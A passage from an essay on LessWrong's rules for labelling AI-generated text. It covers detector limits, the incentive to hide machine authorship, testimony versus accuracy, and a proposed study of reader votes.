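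The moderators settled Nanda's case fairly easily. They said they had not been thinking of dictation when they wrote the policy, and that light editing of a dictated text needed no label. None of his four posts would have triggered the site's detector, and another moderator said the result was fine if he could answer for the claims in them. But a detector measures only whether a text resembles a machine's writing, so it might flag a sincere author who writes like a chatbot and miss an insincere one who disguises the style.

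The labels also have an incentive problem. Several readers said they skip the marked blocks or expect them to be bad, so an honest author loses readers by using one. An author who hides the machine's role loses nothing unless someone finds out, so only the detector and readers' suspicions discourage hiding it. The site also made the blocks subtle, changing little more than the font, to avoid disrupting reading. Some people missed them completely and thought the announcement was breaking its own rule.

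The rules protect testimony more than accuracy, since an author may repeat a model's false claim without a label if they write the sentence themselves. One reader said they would much rather know which facts had come from a model than which words had. A defender of the policy answered that people could already find bad information with a search engine, and that in both cases the author is at fault for not checking. Another commenter thought humans were terrible at testimony too, and wanted to give models their own accounts so that the models could gain or lose karma for what they wrote.

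This episode does not clearly support either of the two arguments. If LessWrong cared only about membership, it could have exempted established users from its automatic check, but it extended the check to them. Its stated reason, that somebody has to answer for each claim, is close to the honesty argument. Yet the moderators stopped relying on authors' own assurances, which suggests that at least one kind of marker is unreliable even among experienced members.

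LessWrong may already have the data for a better test. Before March 2026 the site enforced its rule unevenly, so readers presumably voted on some posts by established users without knowing that a machine had written them. Moderators could use the detector to find those posts, ask experts to rate their content, and compare posts of similar quality by authors with similar karma. If the posts with headers, probabilities and cruxes had earned more votes, readers would have been rewarding these markers even though they didn't express anyone's actual views.
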